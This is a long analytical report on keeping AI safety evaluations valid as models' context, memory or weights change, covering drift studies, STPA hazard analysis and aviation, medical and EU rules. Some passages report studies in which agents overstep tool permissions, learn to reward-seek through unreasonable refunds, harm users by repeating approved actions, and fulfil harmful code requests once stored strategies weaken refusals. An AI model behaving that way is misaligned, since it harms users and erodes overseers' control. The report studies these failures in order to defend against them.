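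Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent carries over to real language models. The small networks were trained on the same kind of problem they were tested on, whereas a language model is trained on ordinary text. The construction also needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and those in the language model LLaMA-7B are far less sparse. Finally, gradient descent on a whole batch of examples ignores their order, but reordering examples in a prompt changes a language model's predictions. Shen and colleagues leave the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

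Other researchers propose different algorithms. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a method that also uses the curvature of the error. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, fail at in-context regression when prompts differ from those in training. This failure looks more like memorisation than a general algorithm, and the paper calls the theory "not settled". Nobody can yet write down the update rule that a stability proof would need.

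### Context as a change of weights

A more general result does not depend on which algorithm the model runs. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that running a model with some context gives exactly the same output as running it without that context on slightly different weights. Let W be the weights that receive the attention layer's output, and let that output be a without the context and a′ with it. The smallest equivalent change is

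ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/|a|²,

because (W + ΔW)a = Wa′.

In the earlier two-weight example, fine-tuning moved the weights from (1, 1) to (3, 1), so the input (1, 0) gave 3 instead of 1. Context can also change the output to 3. If it makes the attention layer pass on (1, 2) instead of (1, 0), the original weights give 3, and the formula yields the fine-tuned weights, (3, 1).

Unlike the weight change from fine-tuning, the equivalent change depends on the question. If the same context turns (0, 1) into (0, 3), the equivalent weights for that input are (1, 3). The change also disappears when the context is removed. *Learning without training* describes the updates as steps of gradient descent, but Dherin and colleagues concede that this form is largely algebraic, since one can write any sequence of additions that way. The result holds even for an untrained network, so it does not show that a model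 learns anything useful from its context. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic network designs.

### Both descriptions are correct

Let c be the context, x the latest request and y the response. Leaving aside random sampling, an agent follows

y = f(c, x) and next c = g(c, x, y).

The function f is the frozen model, and g is the software that decides what goes into the context c. If c counts as input, f never changes, but if c counts as state, as in the enlarged loops of adaptive control, the response to a given x changes over time. The equations are the same either way, so they can't settle whether the model is a fixed component. In practice, the number of values of c that the tests cover matters more than how c is classified.

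Suppose an agent's memory may contain any of 20 standard notes. That allows 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and trying 100 requests on each would take about 105 million tests. Testers could instead try the empty memory, each note alone and every pair, which is only 211 combinations. They would find a failure that two notes cause by themselves but might miss one that needs three. Real notes are free text, so testers can't list every possible note.

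Context can change in several places, and they differ in how long a change lasts and who can undo it.

| Where the change is | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it | How to reset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | until the session ends | the user, and the operator if it keeps logs | start a new session |
| Stored memory | across sessions, until someone deletes it | anyone with access to the store | delete some or all entries |
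| Retrieved documents | as long as searches return them | their readers | block or remove the document; only its owner can correct it |
| Instructions the agent rewrites | in every session that loads them | anyone with access to the file | restore an earlier version |

*DriftGuard* (2026) describes stored memory as a standard component of agents in commercial use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that people can read and edit what an agent has learned in such external stores, which is much harder with weights. Some memories, however, consist of numbers that only the model can use. If several agents load the same instruction file, a line that one agent adds affects all of them.

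### Drift in long sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 57 long sessions between people and AI agents, most of them programming. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, so that the question did not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length. Another model scored from 0 to 3 how far each answer kept an assistant's usual neutral manner. After hours of debugging, for example, a model that normally denies having preferences might depart from this manner by naming Python as its favourite language.

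In a session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than in the comparison. Across the 57 sessions, the effect was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Shuffled text or text from an unrelated session produced a similar shift. These results support the view that context changes behaviour, but not that the change grows as a session continues.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The average over all sessions was 0.165 points with the main scoring model, but estimates from five scoring models differed even in direction. Checks that needed no scoring model showed some practical consequences. Several models wrote much longer answers than necessary, and some Anthropic models more often broke an instruction to output a single command and nothing else. Newer models often avoided such format errors. None of these changes is dangerous in itself, and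 a model's tone is weak evidence about whether it would delete the wrong files.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, go further and argue that drift levels off. They measured the divergence D between a small open model's predicted words and those of GPT-4.1, and fitted

change in D per turn = a + bD.

If b is between −1 and 0, D settles at −a/b. With a = 10 and b = −0.5, for example, it approaches 20 and halves the remaining distance every turn. For one model, reminders of the user's goal lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6. But the conversations lasted only about ten turns. Measurement noise also makes b look negative, because a reading that is high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one.

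A stable average can hide failures in individual runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reviews results from Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to the model's context window (its limit on input) filling up.

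Some drift is easy to reproduce. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents that use tools over many steps stay within their permissions, and ran each task four times. Among tasks in which an agent overstepped at least once, it overstepped in about 83–86% of runs. One run per task would therefore have found most of these tasks, if it continued long enough.

### When an agent remembers what earned approval

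Stored memory can create a feedback loop without any training. An agent acts, receives a rating and saves the episode if the rating is high. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how the agent later retrieves such episodes for similar tasks and uses them as a guide, so it becomes more likely to repeat an action that was once rated highly.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A tester who stopped after 50 rounds would have approved it. This was a single simulated history with only ten test requests at each point, so it shows that a sudden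 change is possible but not how common it is.

In a larger comparison, Shao and colleagues wrote past episodes for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models of the time. Without the episodes, no model acted unsafely. With them, the models chose an action that had earned approval before but harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. In one medical case, the agent told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. The episodes were selected to elicit such actions, so the figure does not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

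Memory can also weaken refusals when the episodes have nothing to do with harm. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. They then asked it for harmful code:

| | Requests refused | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With stored strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With strategies and a warning to treat them only as references | 66.9% | 13.1% |

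The weights were identical in all three cases. The experiment had no control with unrelated text of the same length, so part of the effect may come from the length of the prompt. Even so, an operator who tested the model with an empty memory would have badly misjudged the agent.

### Learning in weights or in text

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares learning in a model's weights with learning in external scaffolding, the prompts and notes around the model. It tests eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, as the model's tasks or the facts it needs change over time.

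Freezing the weights did not prevent forgetting. GEPA repeatedly rewrote the model's standing instructions and kept the versions that scored best. This raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when GEPA then optimised the instructions for biology. With a method that trained the weights while holding the model close to its previous behaviour, performance on all three tasks ended at or above its starting level.

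The advantage reversed on facts that had changed in Wikipedia. GEPA learned the new facts best, although its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The cautious weight training learned the new facts poorly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

Another method changed some weights for each input and then discarded the change. In a task that used company reports from successive years, its performance neither improved nor got worse. Resetting after every input prevented both lasting damage and lasting learning.

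In another test, agents carried out chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the earlier ones. A notebook of advice from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from zero to 40%. Success still fell as the chains grew longer. The other tests used one small model without written reasoning, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current frontier models. But the forgetting shows that a system with frozen weights can lose an ability it had when tested.

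### Resets and limits on memory

The strongest argument for treating a model as fixed is that the operator can fully reset the agent. If the operator deletes everything the agent has accumulated, the next session starts from the context that testers used. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), removing memory whose contents had become harmful sharply reduced unsafe responses.

The reset must cover everything the agent will read again. If the agent has written its mistaken refund rule into a shared project file, deleting its memory won't help once it opens that file. A reset also doesn't recover the refunds the agent has already paid.

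When a conversation gets too long, many agents replace the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. Ding and colleagues found that compaction changed drift by an average of only 0.03 points across 169 events, so it does not work as a reset. A reminder of about 78 tokens worked much better and restored the usual manner in nearly all models. In format tests, a message with the same structure but no mention of the assistant's role worked just as well, so the reminder probably acts as a general prompt to follow instructions. It is an easy precaution, but its success does not show that the cause of the drift is gone.

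Regular resets limit how long a fault lasts. If an operator erases the memory every 50 rounds and a fault starts at a random point, it lasts 25 rounds on average. But resets don't prevent the fault, because the misleading refund could come as early as the third round. They also erase useful experience, such as the notebook that improved success in the email program.

Operators can instead delete only the harmful entries. *DriftGuard* estimates how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in behaviour. This could help against planted memories, some of which stay dormant until a later session. Reading the entries is less reliable, because strategies from ordinary programming tasks may look harmless and still weaken refusals.

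A stricter limit is to let the agent store only a few fields, each with a fixed set of values. If it can remember one of five languages, one of 24 time zones and one of two systems of units, its memory has 240 possible states, and testers can try them all. The current conversation still varies, but only these fields carry over from earlier ones. This suits a booking assistant better than an agent that has to remember how a company's software works.

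### Testing long histories

When an agent needs a large, open-ended memory, testers have to sample realistic histories. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that this will be difficult once memories cover months of work. Developers can generate an artificial memory of the right size, but it may lack the causal chains that form in real use, such as a refund that leads to a rating, which then leads to a new habit. The essay also considers auditing agents at regular intervals during use, which would find such habits but take a lot of resources.

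The copying method in *ContextEcho* makes these audits more practical, since testers can question a copy of a working agent without disturbing the original. They should also give the copy tasks to do, because its answers may not reveal what the agent would do. The tools for these tasks should be simulated, because real ones could let the copy change the same files or accounts as the original.

Twelve copies of one session, each asked 25 questions, give 300 answers but only one independent history. If testers find no serious failure in 57 independent histories, up to about 5% of similar histories could still produce one (with 95% confidence), however many questions they asked in each.

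Old histories are also an imperfect test for a new checkpoint. Ding and colleagues compared their 23 models on a session from a Claude model and did not test how each model drifts in a session it produced itself. A new checkpoint will write different notes and make different mistakes, and its own histories become available only after it has run for some time. Developers could let it work for a few weeks in a simulated company or with a small group of users, then test copies of the resulting agents.

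## How can a hazard analysis stay valid after the system changes?

Testers usually learn which failures to look for from a hazard analysis such as STPA. But retraining a component can make a finished STPA outdated, and repeating the whole analysis after every update is slow. A faster approach is to record the analysis's assumptions and watch for signs that they no longer hold.

### Leading indicators

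*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) turns this idea into a procedure. It uses each system's own hazard analysis to derive leading indicators, which Leveson defines as signs that an assumption behind the system's safety has failed or is weakening. Companies have long looked for more general warning signs, such as a maintenance backlog, with little success. NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before the loss of Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the accident.

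1. The analysts record the assumptions behind each safety constraint. For example, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, can tell pilots to climb or descend. Its designers let pilots switch these instructions off, so that they would not distract anyone during take-off. They assumed that pilots would do this only then or on final approach to parallel runways.
2. The analysts decide which assumptions could fail during the system's lifetime. Leveson wants a yes or a no here, because estimates of probability have often been badly wrong. Boeing's 787 had two battery failures in its first 52,000 flight hours, against an assumed rate of one in 10 million.
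3. Engineers make the assumption harder to break, for instance with an interlock, and prepare for the case where it breaks anyway. They also list foreseeable changes, such as new construction, that will trigger a fresh analysis. Leveson calls these changes signposts.
4. For each assumption that still needs watching, the analysts choose an indicator. They specify how and when someone will check it, and what that person will do if the assumption has failed.

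Leveson wants the response fixed in advance because people under pressure tend to explain away warning signs. Before the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, the chemical plant's operators turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic liquid cool. They also raised the threshold of the temperature alarm, so it could no longer give an early warning. For similar reasons, she suggests that an independent organisation may have to do the checking.

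The evidence that this works is limited but encouraging. Dokas and colleagues tried a related method at a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs. The staff already used six of them, and the plant adopted 14 of the 43. This shows that the method finds signs experienced operators consider worth watching, but not that it prevents accidents.

### A weekly check on a retrained model

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a language model to answer patients' questions and retrains it every week. The model flags its low-confidence answers, and a pharmacist reads those before they go out. The safety constraint is that wrong doses must not reach patients, so unflagged answers must nearly always be right.

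| | |
|---|---|
| Assumption | At most 1% of unmarked answers about doses contain an error |
| Indicator | Errors that pharmacists find in 300 unmarked answers to new questions |
| When | Every week, before the new checkpoint replaces the old one |
| Threshold | Seven errors |
| Action | Keep the old checkpoint until analysts have revisited every unsafe control action that relies on the marks |

If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the sample contains three errors on average and reaches seven in about 3% of weeks, so the chain would hold back an acceptable checkpoint once or twice a year. If an update raises the rate to 3%, the check stops it about 80% of the time. An update that raises it to 2% would get through about 60% of the time, and catching it more reliably would require a larger sample or a threshold that causes more false alarms.

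The chain also needs signposts. If it decides to answer questions about children's doses, the analysts should reexamine the system whatever the indicator shows, because the 1% figure came from questions about adults.

### Adding training and adaptation to the diagram

Analysts can't record an assumption about retraining if the control diagram omits it. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. According to their table, 29 of the papers modelled only the system in operation.

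Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing data, training the model and evaluating it. The developers appear in the diagram as controllers, and test results are part of their feedback. In a case study of automatic emergency braking, the developer designs the reward and the simulated traffic. Analysts can then treat the choice of reward as a control action and look for ways it could be unsafe, such as setting too high a penalty for needless braking. DeepSTPA also divides the neural network into its layers to locate causes more precisely. This division seems hard to apply to large language models, whose layers have less clearly separate functions.

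DeepSTPA covers changes that people make between versions. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) covers systems that reconfigure themselves while running. It adds a managing system above the ordinary controller. The managing system receives information through probes and makes changes through effectors. Its four components monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and they share a knowledge store that serves as their process model. Analysts can then examine each reconfiguration as they would any other control action. For example, a managing system might weaken a car's brakes because its knowledge of the road is out of date.

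Diemert and Weber also sort adaptations by when engineers can show that they are safe:

| Type | Adaptation | When engineers can show that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not affect safety functions | No proof needed |
| I | Chosen from a fixed list | In advance, for all conditions |
| II | Chosen from a fixed list | In advance, but only for conditions that the system must check first |
| III | Not known in advance, or not provable in advance | Only during operation |

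A proof for Type I must cover switching between controllers as well as each controller alone. The two stable controllers that became unstable when they alternated would both qualify if engineers checked them separately. A new checkpoint from open-ended training belongs to Type III, where an analysis done beforehand helps least.

### Safeguards that no longer match the model

In 2026 researchers applied these methods to AI companies themselves. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a generic developer whose coding agents change its own software. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. They derive three constraints from it:

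- The safeguards must match the model at all times.
- If they do not, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model.
- If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, and not restart it until someone has validated the safeguards against its demonstrated abilities.

The mismatch can arise suddenly, when the company installs a new model but keeps monitors calibrated on the old one. It can also develop slowly, as staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressure for productivity. Several safeguards therefore weaken at once, and an error that gets past one is more likely to get past the others. Barrett and colleagues add that people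 may relax controls after a period without accidents, even if they were just lucky.

Another of the eight hazards is that the agent works faster than people can detect and stop a problem. An order to shut the agent down may be correct and still arrive too late. Carlucci and colleagues propose that the company slow the agent or hold back its output until oversight catches up.

They worked only from public documents and did not confirm that any of this happens at a particular company. Their analysis therefore identifies plausible routes to harm but does not estimate how common they are. One gap is in the documents themselves, which name someone who can authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit but nobody with equivalent authority to reduce its use.

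Some hazards can be turned into rules that still apply after an update. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026) propose using STPA to derive enforceable limits on where an agent may send data and in what order it may use its tools. A rule might block outgoing email once the agent has opened a confidential file. Software outside the model would enforce these rules, but someone would still have to revise them when the agent got a new tool.

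### Safety cases with live measurements

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a dynamic safety case, engineers link the claims to measurements taken while the system operates, so they can see which claim a bad result undermines.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, illustrate this with an aircraft that taxis by camera. One safeguard disconnects the neural network when it can no longer be relied on to locate the aircraft. It worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%, and its indicator permits at most two failures in ten uses. Operators then delay the disconnection to get aircraft off the runway sooner. By the original standard, it now fails in four of ten uses. Combining the old and new results gives

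(24 + 6)/(32 + 10) = 71%.

Denney and Pai also revise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. This raises the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi operations, which is still in the same official risk category. If operators also delay emergency braking, the calculation can show, before any aircraft has left the runway, that the chance rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved level.

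The numbers are invented for illustration. Denney and Pai have built a prototype that reads data from simulations or sensors and shows each indicator's state, but they report no trial on a working fleet.

Their formula also assumes stationarity, because it treats the safeguard's chance of success as fixed. Suppose the four failures followed an update instead of a change in procedure. The 24 earlier successes would then belong to a different version, and the new one would have worked in only 60% of its uses. If the old version had 3,200 tests with the same 75% success rate, the new results would barely change the combined figure. A long record can hide a fault in a new checkpoint, so developers should discount or discard old results when they install one.

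### When an evaluation expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety evaluations usually rely on frozen weights, so that people use the same model that was tested. If the weights keep changing during use, people get a series of models that nobody tested. In the essay's example, a coding assistant refuses a request and the user objects. Most such users have legitimate reasons. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant gradually refuses less, although nobody has attacked it. Constant testing does not fully solve this, because the tests may enter the training data and teach the model to pass them.

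The essay proposes four remedies, none of them fully developed:

- **Drift bounds** limit how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and trigger a new evaluation beyond that. The measure matters a great deal. As the earlier example of a hidden trigger showed, a small average change can conceal a complete change on rare prompts.
- **Update logs** record what the model learned and when. They help investigators after an incident more than they prevent one.
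- **Compartmentalisation** separates the parts that keep behaviour safe from the parts that learn. Present networks have no such division, since the same weights serve both purposes.
- **Continuous certification** gives regulators a live view of the model's behaviour in place of a single approval.

The essay also suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. This check could reveal damage before behaviour changes, but the essay acknowledges that researchers lack mature methods for it.

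In a January 2026 essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models. But Cursor releases a new version every five hours, which creates much of the same problem. The essay also excludes memory because people can delete a harmful document. That scope is too narrow, since the coding agent that fulfilled more harmful requests after storing its own strategies had frozen weights.

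### Is STPA only a design-time method?

In *STPD*, Harel (2026) criticises STPA for assuming that engineers can identify most hazards during design, and argues that the number of possible states grows exponentially, so nobody can analyse them all.

The first criticism doesn't apply to Leveson's account, since her indicators are meant to detect changes during operation and prompt a new analysis. It is a fairer criticism of common practice, since most of the papers in Qi and colleagues' survey end with a list of requirements, and Diemert and Weber describe their extension as a design-time method.

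The second charge is overstated, because STPA analysts go through control actions, not states. Carlucci and colleagues examined seven control actions and found 22 ways they could be unsafe. They derived about 250 loss scenarios from these and grouped them into about 30. That is a lot of work for a simple diagram, but it is possible.

A harder problem for Leveson is that analysts can only monitor assumptions they have thought of. In the Waymo case, someone would have had to write down that a new way of predicting traffic must not affect the features for school buses. Harel proposes defining the permitted scenarios and switching to a conservative mode whenever the system can't recognise the current one. This could catch surprises that no indicator covers, but only if the system recognises them, and the simple monitors in the runway experiment did this poorly. Harel also accepts that checks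 during operation make the analysis considerably more complex.

### Can people keep up?

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot study at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that, had they been discovered earlier, would probably not have led to at least four major incidents. That much work is worthwhile for a service that changes slowly, but a developer who releases a checkpoint every five hours would release about 730 in the same period.

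Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this. Ordinary software creates a blank entry for each way each control action could be unsafe, and a language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The model can't skip an entry, but it also drafts the control diagram, so it can still leave a whole controller out of the diagram.

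The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. If an engineer spends five minutes checking each one, reviewing 183 takes about 15 hours, and the developer would release three more checkpoints in that time.

Comparing one analysis with the next is also difficult. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between two models because they had given the same controllers different names. An engineer could easily mistake new wording for a new hazard. The model that drafts the analysis is also a learning component, and the analysis depends on its quality. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of frontier models recovered all eight safety principles that Tetteh and colleagues had derived for such tools, while a weaker pair recovered three. The tool therefore records which model and instructions produced each analysis.

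Developers can check indicators automatically at every release, so that people investigate only the assumptions that fail. But with 14 indicators, a false-alarm rate of 1% each and a release every five hours, staff would have to investigate about five false alarms a week. They might then loosen the thresholds, which is the slow weakening that Carlucci and colleagues describe. If investigating an alarm takes two days, the developer has to either hold back the next nine releases or ship them without knowing whether the assumption still holds.

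## What do regulators require when a learned component is updated?

A developer who can't investigate an alarm before the next release is due must either delay the release or ship it anyway. The law restricts this choice in aviation, medicine and road transport. Aviation authorities want the component to stay unchanged while it operates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The European Union's AI Act defines which changes require a new assessment, and United Nations vehicle rules govern how manufacturers release updates.

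### Aviation freezes the model

EASA, the European aviation safety agency, distinguishes between offline learning, which ends before approval, and online learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing as it learns from operational data. Its 2024 guidance covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval. To freeze a model, engineers turn its weights into constants and remove the software used only for training.

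Developers can still replace or reuse a frozen model. EASA's guidance lists four kinds of change and the assurance objectives that developers must meet again after each:

| Change | Example | New data and labels | Learning objectives (of 16) | Implementation objectives (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | use at another airport | yes | 13 | 11 |
| Application | an aircraft detector must also detect drones | yes | 16 | 12 |
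| Development environment | newer training software | no | 16 | 12 |
| Computing platform | different hardware on board | no | 1 | 12 |

The list has no entry for retraining the same model on newer data for the same job. Such an update would probably be no easier to approve than a change of training software, which already requires developers to meet every learning objective. One objective that is especially relevant to retraining requires them to analyse how much the finished model would change if they replaced some training data, added noise or started from different random weights. If small differences produce very different models, tests of the old version provide little evidence about the new one.

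The guidance isn't binding law, though EASA can already apply it to individual projects. The agency published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that certified environments may not use continuous or online learning during operation. Developers would train offline and introduce updates through controlled, documented changes, while operators monitored performance.

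AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments by September. A second proposal still has to apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation.

In June 2026 the agency also released a proposed new issue of its guidance. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. The announcement does not mention online learning. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself allow a model to keep learning in operation, because a developer can train a model with reinforcement learning and then freeze it.

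Industry is writing a matching standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and don't adapt in operation. It also excludes aviation's two most critical assurance levels, A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The committee presents both limits as precautions with a new technology.

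The first ballot on ED-324 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, so on that schedule the standard is still a draft in early December. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

### When is freezing worth it?

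The main argument for freezing a model's weights is that test results still apply as long as the weights and the conditions stay the same, and every aircraft in the fleet adds evidence about the same component. If 100 aircraft each carried a model that learned from its own flights, they would soon carry 100 different, untested models. Freezing also lets investigators run the same weights again after an accident.

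The argument against freezing a learned component is that the world changes while the component stays the same. Airports change their lights and markings, and hospitals buy new scanners. EASA calls the resulting loss of accuracy model drift and recommends methods to detect it. But a slow approval process delays the repair even after someone detects the drift.

A simple calculation can weigh these two risks. Suppose drift adds d percentage points of error each month, and each update returns the error to its starting level. With T months between updates, the average extra error is dT/2. Suppose each update also has a probability p of introducing a fault that causes harm c before anyone removes it, where one extra point of error for one month counts as 1. The total harm per month is then

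dT/2 + pc/T,

which is smallest when

T = √(2pc/d).

With d = 0.1, p = 5% and c = 10, the best interval is about 3.2 months. If better tests reduce p to 1%, the interval falls to 1.4 months. If p stays at 5% but the world changes a tenth as fast, the interval rises to 10 months.

Freezing a model for years therefore makes sense where conditions change slowly, a faulty update could be disastrous, and tests before release are weak. A runway detector fits this description better than a fraud filter, because fraudsters adapt every week. The calculation averages harm, which is questionable in aviation, where one crash can matter more than years of slightly lower accuracy.

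### Approving changes before they happen

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For the most common type of submission, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the days it waits for the maker's answers. A developer who wanted to retrain every month could not submit each version separately.

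Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

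- **The description of modifications** lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. For software that looks for strokes on brain scans, one entry might be retraining to support a new model of scanner.
- **The modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each version. It includes acceptance criteria, such as a minimum share of strokes that the software must detect.
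- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A plan can't change the device's intended use, so the stroke software could not start looking for tumours. The changes must also be specific enough to test, which rules out an entry such as "improve the model as new data arrive". If a version fails the acceptance criteria, the maker may not release it under the plan.

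Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early example. The software helps medical staff position an ultrasound probe to take images of the heart. The FDA's 2021 action plan for AI software singled out the device for its plan for future modifications. The agency's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that states how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety, and that specifies the tests and acceptance criteria for smaller changes.

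The FDA's guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically, including changes that differ between hospitals. An authorised device could therefore keep learning in use, which EASA's proposal would forbid. But the maker must describe beforehand what may change and how the device will check each result.

The acceptance criteria affect how far performance can fall over successive updates. Suppose the stroke software detects 90% of strokes, and its plan allows each update to lose one percentage point compared with the previous version. After ten updates, it could detect only 80% even though every version had passed. If every update had to stay within one point of the original version, the lowest acceptable rate would be 89%. Similarly, a company that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must by law compare it with the version the FDA reviewed,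 not a later version updated under the plan.

Retries can also weaken the test, as they did for a monitor that judged one proposal at a time. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each one.

The plan's largest gap is side effects that nobody thought to test for. A language model can surprise its users in many more ways than software that only guides a probe. The insecure-code experiments showed that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its answers on unrelated subjects. The plan also covers only changes to the device, although staff may gradually stop checking its results.

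### When does an update count as a new system?

The EU AI Act regulates the change itself. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if

1. the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and
2. it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

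A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, to establish whether it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider settled them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

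This resembles an FDA plan, but an outside authority checks it less often. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The same company therefore describes the permitted changes, approves that description and later judges whether an update is covered. Even an honest provider can misjudge this, because compliance depends on how the update changes the system's behaviour, which the provider may not know until it has tested the new version thoroughly.

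Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The provision seems intended for cases like the earlier loan example.

The wording refers to biased outputs, so it may not cover a video service that steadily drives up everyone's viewing time. It is also unclear whether systems that "continue to learn" include a model that the provider retrains offline every month. Offline retraining creates the same loop as continuous learning, so a sensible reading would include it.

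The Act came into force in August 2024, but its high-risk rules were due to apply later, from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On the new timetable, neither Article 43(4) nor Article 15(4) binds providers in December 2026.

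Obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under Commission guidelines from that year, a company that modifies another company's model usually becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is a reasonable way to decide who must write the documentation, but it is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed. The insecure-code fine-tuning of GPT-4o changed the model's behaviour broadly and would have fallen far below the threshold.

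Aircraft and cars are mostly outside the Act's direct rules. Their own regulators must instead take account of its technical requirements, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to them. These requirements include the duty on feedback loops but not the exception in Article 43(4). Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links the agency's ethics assessment to a related clause, which requires an examination for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This concern remains even if each version is frozen, because engineers may train the next version of an air traffic tool on flights that the current version helped to direct.

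### Software updates in vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156 applies to vehicle software, whether learned or not. The European Union has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. Under the regulation, an update is a package that upgrades software to a new version, including changes to settings, so new weights for a camera network would count.

An authority first audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each release, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update affects any function covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority whether the approval needs to be extended or replaced; otherwise, it can release the update without asking. Inspectors can use identification numbers to check which approved software a car is running.

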